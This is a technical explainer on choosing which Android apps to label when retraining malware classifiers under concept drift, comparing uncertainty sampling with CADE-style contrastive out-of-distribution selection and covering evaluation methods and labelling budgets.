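# Choosing which examples to label for retraining: uncertainty sampling, contrastive out-of-distribution selection and their costs

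## The retraining loop and its labelling budget

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories, such as malicious and harmless software. After training, the examples it has to sort keep changing, and its error rate usually climbs. The standard remedy is to retrain it on recent examples, but those need correct labels, and when experts must supply them, the budget covers only a few. Active learning, a branch of machine learning, addresses this shortage by using a rule, called a selector, to choose which unlabelled examples a person should label.

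Two selectors have attracted particular interest for classifiers in long use. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples on which the classifier's prediction is least certain. Contrastive out-of-distribution selection picks the examples that lie unusually far from every known class. It measures distance in a representation that a neural network has learned by placing similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The two can pick different examples, because a classifier may make a confident but wrong prediction on an example unlike anything in its training data.

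The fullest comparisons of the two come from the detection of malicious Android apps, where the decay is easy to see. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of apps and did not update it. Within six months its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed malware with false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Over a seven-year record, a classifier they never updated missed 38% of malicious apps on average.

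The cause is concept drift, a change over time in the examples a classifier receives or in how they relate to the labels. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of app features X and labels Y between two dates. The features may shift, as when a new malware family introduces behaviour that no earlier app had. Or familiar features may come to indicate a different label, as when harmless apps adopt a permission that used to be a mark of malware. Both selectors can miss this second kind of drift, because an app that looks familiar and gets a confident prediction ranks low on either score, even if its correct label has changed.

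### One round

The unlabelled apps that arrive in a month form the pool, and the labelling budget, B, is the number of them that analysts can label that month. A team starts with a set L of labelled apps and a classifier trained on it. A round then runs as follows.

1. The classifier predicts a label for every app in this month's pool. In an experiment the researchers already hold the true labels, and they count the errors now, before any of these apps enters the training set.
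2. The selector gives each app in the pool a score.
3. The selector picks the B apps with the highest scores.
4. Analysts label those B apps, and the team adds them to L.
5. The team retrains the classifier on the larger L. The new version faces next month's pool, and the round begins again.

Chen and colleagues started with a model trained on apps from 2012 and ran this loop month by month, with a budget of 200 labels in their main comparison. Haque and colleagues tried budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400. An experiment like this, which runs selection, labelling and retraining on past data in date order, is a replay.

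Retraining can use a cold start, which trains a new model from scratch on all of L, or a warm start, which continues training from the old model's weights. Chen and colleagues found that warm start did considerably better for deep networks on malware. They suspect this is because the few hundred new labels are vastly outnumbered by old ones, so they have little influence on a model trained from scratch, whereas a warm start lets training concentrate on them.

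In the basic loop, apps that the selector doesn't select are not used for training. If it selects none from a new malware family, the next model has no examples of that family to learn from, however many of its apps arrived. Some systems also train on the unselected apps, using pseudo-labels, which the model assigns and nobody checks. Haque and colleagues do this, keeping only predictions to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.95.

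### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 new apps arrive in a month, 900 benign and 100 malicious. If the classifier flags 79 apps and 70 of them are malicious, it has missed 30 malicious apps and raised 9 false alarms.

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious apps that the classifier missed, 30/100 or 30%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign apps that it flagged, 9/900 or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged apps that were malicious, 70/79 or about 0.89, and recall is the share of malicious apps that it caught, 70/100 or 0.70. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.89 × 0.70 / (0.89 + 0.70), or about 0.78.

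Accuracy, the share of all apps that the classifier gets right, is 961/1,000, or 96.1%, even though the classifier misses three in ten malicious apps. Nine in ten apps are benign, so accuracy mostly measures how the classifier treats benign apps. A program that classified every app as benign would reach 90% accuracy on the same month, with an FNR of 100% and an F1 of 0.

The false positive rate can mislead in the other direction, because even a small rate produces many false alarms when the number of apps is very large. At 1%, a stream of a million apps with the same mix yields 9,000 false alarms against 70,000 detections. Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, say that security companies accept a rate of about 1% or less.

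### Why the test must follow the calendar

Ten-fold cross-validation, a common way to test a classifier, shuffles the data, splits it into ten parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Shuffling puts apps in the training set that are newer than some of the apps being tested. Malware also comes in families of near-copies, so a random split will usually place members of each family in both the training and test sets, and the classifier's score will partly reflect how well it recognises near-copies of its training apps. When a new family first appears in real use, the training set contains no members of it.

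Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates a detector's scores. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and rebuilt two well-known detectors. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features of an app's code and manifest, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls system functions. Under cross-validation, DREBIN reached an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the same detectors reached 0.58 and 0.32.

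Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. First, every training app must predate every test app. Second, the benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same stretch of time. Otherwise a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by the Android API version they use. Third, the share of malware in the test must match its share in the wild, which they set at 10% for Android, based on estimates from 6% to 18.8%. The DREBIN-style detector, trained on a set with 90% malware, scored 0.45 on a test with 10% malware and 0.94 on a test with 90%. When a test has fewer benign apps, a detector that catches the same share of malware raises fewer false alarms, so its precision is higher.

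To sum up a detector's record in one number they use the area under time, AUT. With F1 computed separately for each of N months,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ ½ [F1(month k) + F1(month k + 1)], for k from 1 to N − 1.

This is close to a plain average of the monthly scores, and a detector that stayed perfect throughout would get 1.

The date of a label matters too. In *Back to the Future*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) studied 1.1 million program files from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with dozens of antivirus engines. The engines often change their verdicts. Of the files scanned more than once, 29.6% were called malware by at least five more engines in the last scan than in the first. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, their detector caught 91% of malware when trained on the final verdicts, but 72% when trained only on verdicts available on the training date. A replay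 that immediately provides the true label of every selected app therefore assumes that analysts label apps correctly and without delay.

The assumption that labels arrive promptly is the more doubtful of the two. Botacin and Gomes simulated a labelling queue on an Android dataset and measured users' exposure by the days that malicious apps went undetected. Late labels raised exposure by about 50% on average. Miller and colleagues tested the other assumption, that labels are correct, by simulating a reviewer who recognised only 80% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of benign files. These errors lowered detection from 90% to 85% at a 1% false positive rate. Late and wrong labels probably harm every selector, but not necessarily equally, because the apps that are hard for a selector may also be hard for the analyst.

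### How scarce the labels are

Haque and colleagues write that analysts can review only around 80 samples a day, while more than 300,000 new Android malware samples appear each month, but both figures are less well supported than they seem.

The figure of 80 reviews a day comes from an experiment by Miller and colleagues. Their system sent a limited number of files each day to a simulated reviewer, which revealed each file's final label. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the detector caught 72% of malware with no reviews, 77% with 10 a day and 89% with 80 a day. The gains flattened out beyond about 80, and most of their other experiments use that budget. Pendlebury and colleagues later cited it as an estimate of what "an average company" could label by hand in a day, and Haque and colleagues treat it as a limit on human analysts, but it is not a measured rate for a company or a person. The flattening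 at 80 also does not carry over to a busier service. The files were roughly a 1% sample of VirusTotal's traffic, about 1,200 new ones a day, so 80 reviews covered one in fifteen. Miller and colleagues expected that a larger stream could need more reviews.

For the 300,000, Haque and colleagues cite AV-ATLAS, the statistics portal of the German testing institute AV-TEST, as it stood in January 2026. AV-TEST's Android chart there covers potentially unwanted apps as well as malware. The text of the institute's overview page, *Malware*, gives a figure only for all platforms together, over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. The security company Kaspersky counts far fewer samples on Android. Its *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Mobile statistics* (2026) reports 304,128 for the whole quarter, or about 100,000 a month. For 2025 it counted just over 815,000, or about 68,000 a month.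 Kaspersky's numbers come from devices that run its own products, so a lower total is to be expected.

The conclusion holds despite the doubts about the figures. Eighty labels a day, weekends included, make 2,400 a month, which is 0.8% of 300,000 samples or 2.4% of 100,000. Both sample totals count only malware. The pool also holds benign apps, which nobody has yet separated from the malware; if one app in ten is malware, 100,000 malicious samples arrive among a million apps. The usual research budget of 200 labels a month is smaller still, at under seven a day.

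Labels take a lot of analysts' time to produce. Botacin (2024), in *What do malware analysts want from academia?*, surveyed 21 professional analysts. None had a fully automated workflow, 10 did their analysis mostly by hand, and 18 had other duties besides analysing malware. Eleven said they very often received variants of samples they had already seen. The survey is small, but this last finding matters for selection, because labelling ten near-copies of one app uses ten labels and teaches the model roughly what one would have.

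Even a tiny labelling budget helps, though. Pendlebury and colleagues updated their two detectors monthly with uncertainty sampling and compared the results with those from no updating and from labelling every new app.

| Labels over two years | AUT of F1, DREBIN | AUT of F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1% of apps) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

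For DREBIN, the first 709 labels, about 30 a month, gave more than half of the improvement that full labelling would give, and a tenth of the labels gave nearly all of it. The table doesn't show how much of this is due to the selector, because it has no random selection of the same size for comparison, and new labels would help somewhat however they were chosen.

Besides paying for labels, the team must retrain the classifier every round and score the whole pool. For a contrastive method, scoring means running a second network or a specially trained one and comparing each app with the training data. Machine time is cheap compared with an expert's time, but the pool is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the labelling budget, so a selector that saves a few labels may need a great deal of computing to do it. The choice between uncertainty sampling and contrastive selection therefore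 depends on which yields the better classifier from the same number of labels and how much computing that takes.

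## How uncertainty sampling ranks examples

*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) introduced the term "uncertainty sampling". Lewis and Gale wanted classifiers that could recognise rare topics in the titles of Associated Press news stories. If one title in 1,000 belongs to a topic, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none, and a classifier can't learn the topic from negative examples alone. In their retraining loop, the classifier estimates the probability that each title belongs to the topic, and a person labels the titles whose probability is closest to 0.5.

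Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on ten topics in a pool of 319,463 titles. Each run began with three positive titles, and the algorithm then requested four labels at a time for 249 rounds, giving 999 labelled titles in total. On six topics the resulting classifier had a higher average F1 than one trained on every label in the pool. In some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to do equally well. That figure overstates the method's advantage, because a classifier shouldn't get worse with more data. Lewis and Gale attributed the decline to their training procedure, which probably kept too many word features when the training set was large. Comparing training sets of equal size is fairer, and uncertainty sampling still did clearly better, since 1,000 random titles mostly gave very poor classifiers. Labelling the titles most likely to belong to the topic gave a lower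 F1 than uncertainty sampling on all ten topics.

### Three formulas

With more than two classes, closeness to 0.5 no longer defines uncertainty, so practitioners use three scores instead. Here p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes, from highest to lowest.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁, and the selector picks the examples with the highest values. In a neural network p₁ is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), softmax being the function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities.
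- Margin is p₁ − p₂, and the selector picks the lowest values.
- Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all classes, and the selector picks the highest values.

If there are only two classes, p₂ equals 1 − p₁. Least confidence is still 1 − p₁, the margin becomes 2p₁ − 1, and entropy becomes −p₁ log p₁ − (1 − p₁) log(1 − p₁), which falls steadily as p₁ rises from 0.5 to 1. All three scores therefore depend only on p₁ and rank the example with the lowest p₁ first, so a detector that classifies apps as malicious or benign selects the same apps with any of them. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) point this out for linear detectors in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, but it holds whenever the two probabilities add up to 1. If a team limits false alarms by flagging an app only when its malware probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, the three scores still pick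 apps near 0.5 rather than near 0.9, where the detector's decisions change.

With three classes, the formulas can rank examples differently. For example, a classifier that names malware families might give app A the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and app B the probabilities (0.45, 0.30, 0.25).

| Score | A | B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.15 | A |
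| Entropy (natural logs) | 0.74 | 1.07 | B |

A is nearly a tie between two families, with the third almost excluded, and the margin formula uses only the top two probabilities. B has a clearer leader, but its probability is spread over all three families, which raises its entropy. Margin is arguably better for reducing wrong labels, since a label for A bears directly on a choice that the classifier could easily get wrong. Entropy makes more sense for a team that cares about the whole set of probabilities.

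### Disagreement between versions of a model

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the example is ambiguous, so that even a perfect model would be uncertain. It can also mean that the training data aren't yet enough to determine the right prediction. A label helps much more in the second case, but a single classifier's output doesn't distinguish the two.

The Bayesian approach treats the network's weights as uncertain and looks at many plausible settings of them. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, do this cheaply with dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. They leave dropout on when the network makes predictions and run each example through it T times. Each pass uses a slightly different network and returns its own probabilities, pₜ. They can then apply any of the formulas above to the average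 of the passes, or compute a score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement):

BALD = H[average of the pₜ] − average of H[pₜ],

where H is entropy. The first term is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain. The second is low when each pass is certain by itself. Both hold at once only if the passes confidently contradict one another. Houlsby and colleagues, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), who devised the score, describe it as a search for the input on whose outcome the possible parameters disagree most.

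Suppose two apps both have an average malware probability of 0.5 across the sampled networks. For the first app, every network returns 0.5. For the second, half return 0.99 and half return 0.01. Least confidence, margin and entropy, applied to the averages, give both apps the same score. BALD subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction, so the first app scores 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 and the second scores 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. Either label for the second app would be strong evidence against half of the networks.

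It is less clear how much subtracting the second term helps in practice. Gal and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits and counted the labels it needed to reach 5% error. Random selection needed 835, entropy 355, BALD 335, and least confidence, computed on the averaged passes, 295. BALD's subtraction gave no advantage over least confidence, the simplest formula, perhaps because few digits are truly ambiguous.

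The passes all come from one trained network, so their predictions may be too similar. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) calls this problem mode collapse and addresses it by combining several networks. Another doubt is that BALD favours examples that are informative about the model's parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that these can differ from the examples that are informative about the predictions that matter, because the score ignores which inputs the model will have to classify. An unusual app can score high even if nothing like it appears again. For a classifier under drift, the inputs that matter are next month's, which are not available when this month's examples are selected.

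### Near-copies in one batch

Every score so far rates examples one at a time, but a selector has to fill its whole labeling budget before the model is retrained. Near-copies of a highly uncertain example are also highly uncertain, so they may take up most of the top of the ranking. Lewis and Gale limited this by taking half of each batch from just above a predicted probability of 0.5 and half from just below, so exact duplicates of one example could fill at most half the batch.

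Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, tested batch selection on a set of handwritten digits in which each image appeared three times with a little added noise. Picking the ten images with the highest BALD scores in each round did worse than picking ten at random. They propose scoring the batch jointly, by how much information all its labels together would give about the model's parameters.

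The second app in the earlier example scores 0.64 on its own. If the pool holds an exact copy, ordinary BALD gives the pair a score of 1.27. The joint score is only 0.68, because once analysts have labelled one copy, the other adds almost no information.

There are too many possible batches to score them all, so Kirsch and colleagues build the batch one example at a time, adding whichever example raises the joint score most. They prove that, under their model, the resulting batch gets at least 63% of the best possible score. The joint score is hard to compute because each added app doubles the number of possible label combinations in a two-class problem, so they estimate it by sampling after the first few examples. They tested the method on batches of ten images, but a malware round usually selects 200 apps, and a single ambiguous family of near-copies could use up all 200 labels.

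### Why labels near the boundary are worth more

Uncertainty sampling amounts to labelling the points closest to a classifier's decision boundary, where its prediction changes. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta illustrates the appeal with a threshold on a line. Everything left of some unknown point is negative and everything right of it is positive. A learner that labels random points needs roughly 1/ε labels to reduce its error to ε. A learner that chooses its points can label the middle one, discard the half of the line that the answer settles, and repeat. This takes about log₂(1/ε) labels, or about 20 when random labelling needs a million, because a label near the current boundary rules out many of the thresholds still possible, while a label far away usually confirms what all of them predict.

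On most real data, even the best classifier of the chosen type makes some errors. Suppose its error rate is ν and the learner will tolerate an extra error of ε. Dasgupta cites a proof that, for some data, any active learner needs a number of labels proportional to ν²/ε², compared with ν/ε² for random labelling. Once ε is small compared with ν, active learning therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ν, or 20 at an error rate of 5%. That saving is still useful, but it no longer grows as ε shrinks.

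A poor first model causes a more serious problem for retraining. Dasgupta's example again puts the data on a line, in four groups that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points from left to right. The first group is negative, the second is positive, the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth is positive. The best threshold lies between the first two groups and misclassifies 2.5% of the data. Suppose the learner labels a few random points and misses the second group. With ten labels, the chance of this is 60%. If the sample comes from the two big groups at the ends, the first threshold falls somewhere in the third group, and so does every later query. The learner settles on the change of label inside the third group and misclassifies the whole second group, a 5% error that further labels will not reduce.

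Lewis and Gale saw a milder form of this. When the three starting titles represented a topic badly, their algorithm took many rounds to find more positive examples.

The algorithms that Dasgupta recommends avoid the trap by considering every classifier that fits the labels so far and requesting a label wherever any two of them disagree. In the example, thresholds on both sides of the second group are still possible, so the algorithms would request a label for a point there. It is impossible to track every setting of a deep network's weights that fits the data. Dropout passes and ensembles can be seen as rough substitutes that sample a few of these settings, but they miss any group on which all the samples agree.

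### When there are too few labels

Uncertain examples may also be the wrong choice even when the uncertainty scores are accurate. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that a learner with few labels should label typical, easy examples instead of uncertain ones.

Their model splits the data into two regions that the learner masters separately. Region 1 holds a share p of the data and is easier to learn. After m₁ labels in region 1 and m₂ in region 2, the total error is

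p · E(m₁) + (1 − p) · E(αm₂),

where E is a falling error curve and each label in region 2 is worth only α labels in region 1. Random sampling divides m labels in proportion, pm to region 1 and (1 − p)m to region 2. Moving a label from region 2 to region 1 lowers the total error if

E′(pm) / E′(α(1 − p)m) > α(1 − p) / p,

where E′ is the slope of the curve. Hacohen and colleagues work this out for E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. The left side is then e^(−0.78m), the right side is 0.025, and the two are equal at m ≈ 4.7, in the units of the idealised curve. Below that point extra labels should go to the easy region, because a label in the hard one hardly lowers the error yet. Above it they should go to the hard region, because the learner has nearly finished with the easy one.

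The result assumes that the learner masters the regions independently, that both regions follow the same curve apart from the factor α, and that error falls with every label and eventually reaches zero. The preference is guaranteed to reverse if the curve drops faster than any power of m and meets some technical conditions, and it reverses exactly once if the curve is exponential. Other curves can also produce a reversal. Hacohen and colleagues prove the reversal for a pair of linear classifiers on cleanly separable data, given some technical conditions, but their evidence for deep networks is experimental. The theory does not specify how many labels count as few for a given task. Hacohen and Weinshall, in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), propose SelectAL, which tests which regime a problem is in before choosing a strategy.

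Uncertainty sampling does badly with few labels even when the uncertainty scores come from a well-trained network, so a barely trained network's poor scores can't be the only cause. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on the full labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used its margins to choose examples for another network that started with ten labels. This did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

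TypiClust finds typical examples without labels by measuring how densely examples are packed in an embedding. An encoder network turns each example into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that distances between examples can be computed. An example's typicality is 1 divided by its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. TypiClust groups the pool into clusters and selects for labelling the most typical example in each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. It beats uncertainty sampling when there are very few labels but loses to it when there are many.

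Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, analyse the full sequence of training a first model, selecting examples with it and retraining. Earlier theory had mostly assumed that the first model used none of the labelling budget. In their setting, the learner has a pool of n examples and may label a share γ of them. It labels a part ψ of that share at random and trains a first classifier on those examples. It then labels the examples closest to that classifier's boundary until the budget runs out, and trains the final classifier on all the labelled examples. Cui and Lu derive the final error exactly, in the limit where n and the number of features grow in a fixed ratio. The derivation relies on strong assumptions: linear classifiers, features drawn from independent Gaussian distributions, and labels that follow a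 linear rule without noise.

With a fixed total budget, the best value of ψ lies between the extremes. If ψ is small, the first classifier is poor and selection based on it picks uninformative examples. If ψ is large, little budget remains for selection. The error also peaks when the number of first-stage labels roughly equals the number of features, because the first classifier overfits and biases the selection. The final model then does badly even though its training set is no smaller. Cui and Lu found the same U-shaped curve when they used logistic regression to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption alone.

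They also tested the advice to prefer easy examples. When the pool had as many examples as features, labelling those far from the first classifier's boundary was consistently worse than labelling those close to it. Labelling the far examples worked better when the learner was given the true boundary. This is compatible with what Hacohen and colleagues found. Easy examples can help a learner that has few labels, but a classifier trained on few labels is bad at identifying them, and TypiClust doesn't rely on such a classifier.

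Neither model includes drift. A team that retrains monthly already has a classifier trained on thousands of labelled apps, so it doesn't need to use this month's labelling budget to build one. It probably has many labels for familiar kinds of app but none for a family that appeared last week, so the classifier that selects examples has learned only from the familiar kinds.

### Confident errors

Uncertainty sampling is weakest on errors that the classifier makes with confidence, because its scores come from the classifier's own output. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju et al., 2016) illustrates this with a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may learn colour instead of features such as noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Uncertainty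 sampling ranks the white dog near the bottom of the pool, so nobody labels it and the retrained model makes the same mistake. Lakkaraju and colleagues call such cases unknown unknowns and hold that active learning can't discover them. In malware detection, the counterpart is a new family that resembles harmless apps in the features the detector uses.

That conclusion applies only to a selector that always takes the top-ranked examples. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) analyses a randomised version, in which more uncertain examples are more likely to be selected. It proves that, given enough rounds, this version will very probably select at least one example from any group of confident errors of a given size, though this can take a long time. If a team gives 20 of its 200 monthly labels to random picks and the group makes up 1% of the pool, the chance of selecting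 at least one of its examples is 18% in the first month and 91% within a year, by which time a malware family may have disappeared.

The trouble is partly built into the usual kind of network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a plain linear formula in each. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number t. Beyond some value of t the point never leaves its region, and the raw score of each class k becomes

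fₖ(tx) = t · (vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are constants of that region. The gap between the top class and any other now grows in proportion to t, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. If the gap between two classes is t/2, the top class gets 73% at t = 2 and 99.995% at t = 20. Nothing in the training data supports that certainty. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, provided that no region gives two classes identical slopes, which they consider a very weak condition. They conclude that methods which work on the classifier's output can't recognise such inputs. BALD escapes only in part. Each dropout pass is itself a ReLU network and becomes certain far from the data, so the score stays high only if different passes settle on different classes.

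The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, and many Android detectors describe an app by zeros and ones that record which features it has, so their inputs cannot grow this way. Even so, nothing in an ordinary network makes its confidence fall as inputs become less like the training data. How often detectors are confidently wrong on new malware has to be measured.

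Changes to the network can remove high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probabilities to images of random noise, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, an older design, don't have the problem. These networks compute their output from the distances between an input and the training examples, and their probabilities become nearly equal when the input is far from all of them.

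## How contrastive selection ranks examples

A contrastive selector, like a radial basis function network, scores an example by its distance from the training data, but it doesn't have to replace the classifier. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so they show only how much better an app fits one class than another. A contrastive selector measures the distance to each class separately, so it can show that an app is far from all of them.

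Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) designed CADE, the main selector of this type, to detect malware from families absent from the classifier's training data. CADE also shows analysts which features set a flagged app apart, but selection requires only the detector.

### Why distances between raw features fail

The simplest way to find unusual apps would be to compare their feature lists directly. In Drebin, the Android dataset that Yang and colleagues used, each app is a list of zeros and ones recording which permissions, system calls and web addresses it contains. According to the supplement to *CADE* (2021), the list covers between 5,055 and 7,296 features, depending on which apps are in the training set, and each app has few of them. Removing the features that hardly vary leaves 1,340 in the main example.

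With so many features, distances tend to become alike. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved this under a condition on d, the distance from a random query to a random data point. If the variance of d/E[d] shrinks to zero as the number of features m grows, then for any small ε the farthest data point is almost certainly no more than (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest. Independent features with the same distribution satisfy the condition, because the squared distance is then a sum of m terms whose average grows in proportion to m and whose spread grows only in proportion to √m. In simulations, the difference between nearest and farthest began to blur with as few as 15 features. The theorem doesn't cover data in tight clusters when the query falls inside one, because that cluster stays clearly nearer than the rest.

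Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, argue that the main obstacle is irrelevant features rather than this convergence. Irrelevant features can hide an outlier that deviates in only a few features. An outlier that deviates in every feature becomes easier to detect as features are added.

Suppose 1,300 of an app's features are noise, each present in 5% of apps regardless of family. Two apps then differ in about 124 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. An app from a new family might also differ in ten features that matter, such as those for sending text messages. The total of about 134 differences is within the ordinary variation between two apps of the same family. The new app would stand out if the distance counted only the features that matter, so the selector needs a distance that gives little weight to the noise.

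### How CADE learns a distance

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on pairs of similar and dissimilar examples. In work on images, a similar pair is often two altered copies of one picture, so the method needs no labels. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no comparable way to alter a malware example, so similar pairs must be chosen using labels. Two apps count as similar if they belong to the same class.

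CADE's network is an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the features x of an app into a short embedding z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z. For Drebin the encoder's layers narrow from 1,340 numbers to 512, 128, 32 and finally 7. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · [(1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)²],

averaged over training apps and pairs of them. Here x̂ is the rebuilt app and d is the distance between the embeddings of two apps, while y is 0 if the two belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. Yang and colleagues set the margin m to 10 and the weight λ to 0.1.

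The part in square brackets is the contrastive loss. Two apps of the same class at distance 3 add 9 to the loss, and less as they move closer. Two apps of different classes at distance 4 add (10 − 4)² = 36, and nothing once they are at least 10 apart. Without the margin of 10, the network could reduce its loss forever by pushing classes further apart.

The part before it, ‖x − x̂‖², is the reconstruction loss, which penalises embeddings that discard too much of the app. This probably helps with new families, because an encoder trained only to separate the known classes could discard every feature that doesn't distinguish them, including those that make a new family different. The protection is limited, since seven numbers can't hold everything about an app. The encoder also can't use features that are absent from the training data, such as a new system call, because its input has no place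 for them.

Training controls only the positions of the known classes. Yang and colleagues expect apps from an unseen family to land far from all of them, but no part of the loss enforces this.

### From distances to a score

CADE then summarises each known class with three numbers or lists of numbers and compares every new app with them.

1. For each class, it averages the embeddings of the training apps to get a centroid.
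2. It measures the distance from each of those apps to the centroid and takes the median distance.
3. It computes the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between those distances and their own median, multiplied by 1.4826. For data with a normal distribution, the multiplier makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation.
4. For a new app at distance d from the centroid of a class, the score for that class is |d − median| / MAD.
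5. The app's overall score is the smallest of its class scores. If this exceeds 3.5, the app lies outside every known class and CADE flags it.

Dividing by the MAD gives a widely spread class a wider boundary than a tight one. Because the MAD is based on medians, a few stray training apps hardly change the boundary, whereas they would inflate a standard deviation. Yang and colleagues measure distance to centroids instead of to the nearest training app because one outlier in the training data could make a strange new app look familiar.

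For example, suppose benign apps have a median distance of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.5, and the only known malware family has a median of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2. App A lies 4.0 from the benign centroid and 2.4 from the family's. It scores (4.0 − 2.0)/0.5 = 4.0 for the benign class and (2.4 − 1.0)/0.2 = 7.0 for the family. The smaller score, 4.0, is above the 3.5 threshold, so CADE flags the app. The table shows three more apps.

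| App | Distance to benign centroid | Benign score | Distance to family centroid | Family score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| C | 3.9 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 3.8 |
| D | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

CADE flags App B even though it lies almost exactly at the centre of the benign class. The formula uses |d − median|, the absolute difference between an app's distance d from the class centroid and the median distance for that class, so an app much closer to the centroid than usual scores as high as one much further away. Using d − median instead would remove the problem.

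How much this matters depends on the number of dimensions in the embedding. If a class formed a round Gaussian cloud, an app exactly at its centroid would score about 2.2 in three dimensions, 3.6 in seven and 16 in 128. The score rises because, in many dimensions, nearly all points of such a cloud lie in a thin shell around the centre. Yang and colleagues used seven dimensions for Drebin and three for their other dataset, while Chen and colleagues used 128 when they adapted CADE to their own classifier. Few apps should land near the centroid, but any that did would count as extremely unusual.

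Yang and colleagues use this score only to decide which apps CADE flags. They then rank the flagged apps by plain distance to the nearest centroid, so that analysts see the furthest ones first. In the table, plain distance gives the order C (3.9), A (2.4), D (1.9), B (0.2), while the normalised score gives D, A, C, B. Plain distance puts app B last by a wide margin, but it favours apps near loose classes. App C ranks above app D because it is further from a centroid, even though it is less unusual for the class it is near. Chen and colleagues, who ran CADE as a monthly selector, instead picked the apps with the largest normalised distance to the nearest known family. Two experiments described as using CADE may therefore select different apps.

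A single centroid and threshold also work well only for a class that forms one compact group. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) used the same encoder to compare the MAD rule with thresholds from DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of any shape, and got a higher overall F1 with DBSCAN. *FARM* (2026) likewise did better with DBSCAN clusters than with one centroid per family and a cut-off at the 95th percentile of distances. On network traffic, however, *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that distance to the centroid worked better than distance to the nearest neighbour. Its loss groups benign traffic into a single concentrated cluster, the shape a centroid describes best.

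### Finding an unseen family

Yang and colleagues tested CADE by withholding one class at a time. They used the eight malware families in Drebin with at least 100 samples that they could label reliably, which gave them 3,317 malicious apps and no benign ones. In each of eight runs, they left one family out of training and put it in the test set, along with the newest fifth of the apps from the other seven families. They did the same with IDS2018, a dataset of network connections, using 130,702 records covering benign traffic and three kinds of attack.

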